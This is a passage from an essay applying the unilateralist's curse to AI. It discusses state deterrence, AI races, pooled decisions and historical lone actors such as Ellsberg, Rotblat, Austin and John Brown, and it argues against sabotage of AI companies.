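States are a harder case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear kind. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none should try. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another clearly how they would escalate and to be open about their large AI facilities.

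Deterrence depends on things that a lone attacker can't offer. A government can say in advance what it objects to, check whether the other side has complied, and withdraw its threat in return. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. A company threatened by an anonymous individual doesn't know what would satisfy that person, and that person's promises wouldn't bind the next attacker. In some countries, governments also answer to courts and voters.

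States are still subject to the curse. Each government decides for itself whether a rival's project is intolerable, and the most alarmed one acts first. Suppose ten states are watching a project, and attacking it would be a mistake with V* = −2. If they all judge naively, there is a 21 percent chance that at least one attacks. The state it attacks might have nuclear weapons.

States can also race. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the beliefs behind such a race make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers and the risk that the winner loses control of it.

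### A rule for both sides

If the five companies and five opponents of AI pooled their honest estimates and followed the average, they would make the wrong choice less than once in a thousand cases. Real errors overlap too much for pooling to work that well, but it would still reduce mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest in the 2013 version that people may have a moral reason to promote institutions that make unilateralist situations rarer, especially in matters of global importance.

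An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, along with strong public support. The letter had more than 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter described it. Such a ban would bind every company, including the one least worried about the risks. But its conditions would be hard to meet, and it could delay a good system for a long time if experts did not agree.

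A procedure that only the companies joined would be less attractive, so outsiders need a real say in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle could make powerful groups more powerful by helping them coordinate, and give the example of mafia bosses whose cartel survives because none of them breaks the agreement. Critics of the employees' statement similarly suspected that the big companies were protecting their position.

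Agreement between countries matters too. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion under Sharpe's essay, opposed an early American pause without China, because it would narrow America's lead and leave less time for safety work when that work mattered most. Another participant replied that China might slow down as well, since it partly follows the leader. Shulman preferred a treaty under which each government would restrain its own companies. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that governments could check compliance, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI.

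Opponents of AI would also have to accept such a procedure. If it allowed a system they feared, they could campaign to reverse the decision but could not attack the company that built it. An opponent who would obey only the decisions they agreed with is in the same position as a company that would do the same.

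## Have people who acted alone often been right?

A rule that holds everyone to a shared decision also restrains dissenters who turn out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own principle of conformity. They admit that the world might not be better off if people in the past had all followed it, because much of what we now call progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. The 2013 version of their paper gives the example of Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call embarrassing.

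A fair historical test would need cases in which one person's choice was decisive, others with the same aims had declined to act, and the results are now known. Four of the paper's cases come close, but none meets all three conditions.

### Ellsberg, the Progressive, Rotblat and Austin

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Many other people had clearance to read it and could have leaked it. Most of them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues accept that keeping quiet looks like the wrong choice.

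But his colleagues' silence was poor evidence about the value of a leak, because leaking would have put their careers and freedom at risk. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also points out that most of them had been involved in the conduct the papers exposed. Ellsberg also relied on other people's judgment more than the example suggests. He first tried to get members of Congress to release the papers. When that failed, newspaper editors had to decide whether to print them, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the government could block publication.

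In 1979, the American magazine The Progressive published an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, a secret that only a few governments knew. Its staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build one, but thought that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions that concerned everyone. A court order delayed publication for about six months, until a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped its case. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. We may never find out, because a government that had used the article would have good reason to hide it. Judging lone actors by their historical record will tend to miss harms of this kind.

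The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion. In Bostrom and colleagues' account, he vowed to tell nobody, changed his mind when war broke out, confided in colleagues and so "unilaterally triggered" Britain's atomic bomb project. But according to his biography, *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025), Rotblat had already told his old professor in Warsaw in August 1939, just before the war, that a bomb was feasible. He then made the same argument to James Chadwick, who ran the Liverpool laboratory where Rotblat worked.

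Britain would probably have started its bomb project without Rotblat. Physicists in Paris had published on the possibility of a chain reaction in April 1939, and the government's bomb committee grew out of a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Birmingham in March 1940.

Rotblat is a better example of how a careful person's estimate can change. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one if he had it. He joined the American project at Los Alamos in early 1944 and soon saw that the work took far more effort than Germany could manage. He left at the end of the year, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their attempt long before. Brown adds that the circumstances were much more complicated than Rotblat later made them sound. Rotblat withdrew only his own labour, and the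 others finished the bomb without him.

The fourth case is Thomas Austin, whose imported rabbits overran Australia. Many people had already released rabbits there when he did so in 1859, although Bostrom and colleagues present him as someone who did what many others could have done but hadn't. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, found more than 90 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits in Australia before Austin's release. Most of the early releases on the mainland failed, and Peacock and Abbott suspect that native predators ate the rabbits.

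Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the genes of 62 rabbits from across the mainland and traced all but five to the 24 animals that arrived for Austin on Christmas Day 1859. Earlier imports had mostly been domestic rabbits, while his had wild ancestry and probably coped better outdoors. Within about 50 years rabbits had spread across almost all of the continent, and the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* puts their cost to the economy at more than $200 million a year.

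Austin clearly did great harm, but he was hardly alone in his optimism. *How wild rabbits shaped the wide brown land* (Myrtle, 2017) describes how his estate became popular for shooting parties. Queen Victoria's son Prince Alfred visited in 1867 and shot about 500 rabbits in a day. If Austin had asked his fellow landowners in 1859, they would probably have told him to go ahead. The principle of conformity would not have saved Australia, because nearly everyone shared his mistake. The case does show that judging an act by earlier attempts can be misleading, since dozens of earlier releases had been harmless.

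### How Bostrom and colleagues reply

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that history may give too favorable a picture of people who act alone, because we remember the ones who succeeded, perhaps because successes have been rarer than failures but more extreme. This is plausible, but lone action could still have done more good than harm overall. If nine lone acts each do one unit of harm and a tenth does twenty units of good, most of the acts fail but the world is eleven units better off. Fully answering the objection would require adding up the benefits and harms, which nobody has done.

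They reply that the people able to leak were the wrong people to ask about Ellsberg's disclosure. The American public and opponents of the war might well have voted for it, so a wider reference group could have approved. Choosing the group after the event carries some risk of picking whichever one gives the answer one likes. But the public had a strong claim to be asked, since it was their government and their war. Widening the group would not help justify sabotage, because almost any broad group would reject a saboteur's plan.

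Another reply is that the curse is a real bias even if lone action has done more good than harm overall. The curse leads people to act alone too often, but fear of authority has the opposite effect. If scholars in past centuries were far too obedient, the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of defiance.

The 2013 version adds the reply that past mavericks may have been lucky, as a gambler can bet foolishly and win. Bostrom and colleagues argue that such luck could last for centuries if the bets were connected. Suppose each of a hundred bets has a 40 percent chance of winning a dollar and a 60 percent chance of losing one. If the bets are independent, the gambler has less than a 2 percent chance of coming out ahead. If they all depend on the same event, the chance is 40 percent. The mavericks may in effect have made and won one large bet that science and innovation would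 pay off.

These last two replies give different advice. If the mavericks were lucky, people today should adopt the principle. If the curse made up for excessive obedience, and people are still too obedient, removing only the curse could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that obedience has weakened since the Enlightenment, at least in science, where careers now depend on being original and first.

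### Two responses to the paper

In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (2020), David Hornbein argues that the pressure to conform is as strong as ever. People copy those around them, stay loyal to their friends and their side, and punish dissenters with anything from a withheld promotion to execution. Above all, better ways of doing things are very hard to find, and a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle to progress in every field. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, Hornbein thinks the dangers are already widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem. He wants people who oppose an action to explain what specific harm it would do, instead of appealing to a vague rule that favours doing nothing.

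As evidence, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* names four more people who did good by acting alone:

- Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.
- Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis.
- Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands before delivering babies.
- Harriet Tubman led enslaved people to freedom.

Hornbein chose these people because they succeeded, so the list can't show how often lone action works. They also bear little resemblance to a bomber. Petrov helped prevent an irreversible act. Semmelweis could count how many mothers died before and after the handwashing began, so other doctors could check his results. Schindler and Tubman broke the law, but their opponents were mostly defending murder or slavery rather than reaching a different judgment about the common good, so their opposition was no evidence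 that a rescue would do harm.

Another reader asked what older technology had let one person have a massive influence, and a commenter could think only of weapons used to kill important people. The commenter would have preferred the victim to live in every assassination that came to mind. This is one person's recollection, but assassination is closer to sabotage than anything on Hornbein's list.

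Hornbein reasonably demands specific arguments, and opponents of sabotage can point to the victims, the likely political backlash, and how easily companies replace people and equipment. His criticism works best against people who cite the curse to end a discussion about a picket or a publication without saying what would go wrong.

Armstrong accepts the paper's argument and asks where it matters in practice, since society already has many ways to catch individual mistakes. Countries negotiate before they do anything that affects the whole world. Drug trials screen out dangerous molecules even when the chemists who made them were optimistic. An entrepreneur with an unpopular idea will probably fail, but it is still good that many people try, because the market keeps only the good ideas. Courts, politics and universities also get useful results from biased people by setting them against one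 another.

He sees three areas where these arrangements fail. The first is small risks of enormous harm, because disasters are too rare for society to learn from them. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists assessed with safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. The second is anything governments regulate badly, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s. The third is new technology, which usually arrives before there are any rules for it. He wrote in 2016 that future AI belongs to all three.

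That warning was mainly for technology companies, and it supports the complaint that they should not trust their own first judgment. It also applies to sabotage, even though the law against arson is neither new nor weak. Armstrong's examples work because someone checks the idea before it can do much damage. Criminal law threatens punishment beforehand, and the police sometimes stop a plot, but nobody examines whether the attacker's theory is correct. A bad theory about sabotage may get its first test in the attack itself, without anything like the trial that rules out a bad molecule. The attacker's victims also never agreed to the risk, unlike the entrepreneur and investors who suffer most of the harm from a business mistake.

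### Telling people something and destroying something

In most of the admired cases, someone revealed or argued something, as Galileo did by publishing and Ellsberg did by leaking the Pentagon Papers. A commenter on Hornbein's post notes that writing spreads only if an audience wants it, so many people have to agree before it can have any effect. If Ellsberg had overestimated the importance of the papers, editors could have turned them down and readers could have ignored them.

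Someone who destroys a laboratory's equipment or kills a researcher gives nobody that chance. An employee who leaks proof that a company has hidden a danger also helps the public judge the company, while an attack on the same company gives the public no new evidence and probably makes people less willing to listen to the person who presents the existing evidence.

But disclosure isn't always safe. A published weapon design can cause harm if just one reader is willing to use it, so publishing it creates a new unilateralist situation among the readers. That is the worry about The Progressive's article and the airborne virus in Bostrom and colleagues' imaginary case. An employee who released a dangerous AI model for anyone to download would take a similar risk. Disclosure is easiest to defend when its effects depend on many people coming to agree, as they did with the Pentagon Papers.

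### John Brown

John Brown led perhaps the best-known act of small-group violence that many people now defend. In October 1859 Brown, a white abolitionist, and 21 followers raided the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to arm enslaved people and start a revolt. The first person they killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railway worker. No general uprising followed, marines captured Brown within two days, and Virginia hanged him that December. Slavery ended six years later, after the Civil War.

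Historians disagree about whether John Brown helped end slavery. In *John Brown, Abolitionist* (2005), David Reynolds argues that the raid hastened the Civil War and therefore the end of slavery. Sean Wilentz, who reviewed the book, regarded Brown as a terrorist and credited Lincoln and the antislavery politicians instead. Some historians of the 1930s and 1940s, such as Avery Craven and James Randall, thought the war was avoidable and blamed extremists on both sides for it. So even scholars who agree that Brown made war more likely can disagree about whether that was good.

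The opinion that best fits the curse came from Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become its most famous opponent. John Brown asked him to join the raid on Harpers Ferry. Douglass shared Brown's aim and did not reject violence in principle, but he refused, warning that the attack would turn the country against them and that Brown would never get out alive. He was right about Brown's fate, and the raid failed to achieve what Brown intended. Yet Douglass later honoured Brown as the man who began the war that ended slavery. If that is true, Brown did good through a war he had not planned, in which roughly 700,000 people died. Brown was still badly wrong about what the raid itself would achieve.

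The comparison also makes an attack on an AI company look more justified than it is. Slavery was a present and undeniable crime against four million people who had no vote and no legal way out, while extinction from AI is a forecast that informed people dispute. Brown's raid deepened a division between two regions, and the side opposed to slavery had the larger population and most of the industry. People who want to halt AI need rival governments to cooperate, so it is hard to see how a similar division would help them. Brown's example shows that political violence can come before a great good, and possibly contribute to it, but it gives people very little help in predicting whether their own attack would do so.

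### Is there already enough restraint?

Law and moral feeling discourage violence far more strongly than they discourage leaks or eccentric research. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if a group is already biased against acting alone, their principle could make the bias worse. Someone might therefore argue that people are already restrained enough, perhaps too much, and don't need another reason to defer to others.

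For most people this is probably right. But the principle of conformity requires only enough restraint to cancel the curse. If the law against arson already provides that much, a person who obeys the law has done what the principle requires. Someone planning an attack is proposing to exempt themselves from a restraint that everyone else has kept, and the principle requires no extra caution of them beyond that restraint.

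Restraint that is strong on average can also fail if a few people lack it. Suppose a thousand people can each carry out an act with V* = −1, and each would break the law to do it only if they estimated its value above +3. Someone would then have to overrate the act by more than 4, and under the usual bell curve the chance that anyone does is about 3 percent. Now suppose that ten of the thousand feel no such restraint and will act on any estimate above zero. The average threshold falls only from 3 to 2.97, but the chance that someone acts rises to 83 percent.

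The ten who might attack someone may be in a crisis, or have friends who admire daring and despise caution. General appeals for more deference, like promises of nonviolence, will mostly reach the other 990, who were never likely to attack anyone. Some of those 990 might have organised a protest, published an awkward finding or reported their employer, and a movement that preached conformity to all its members could lose much of that useful dissent.
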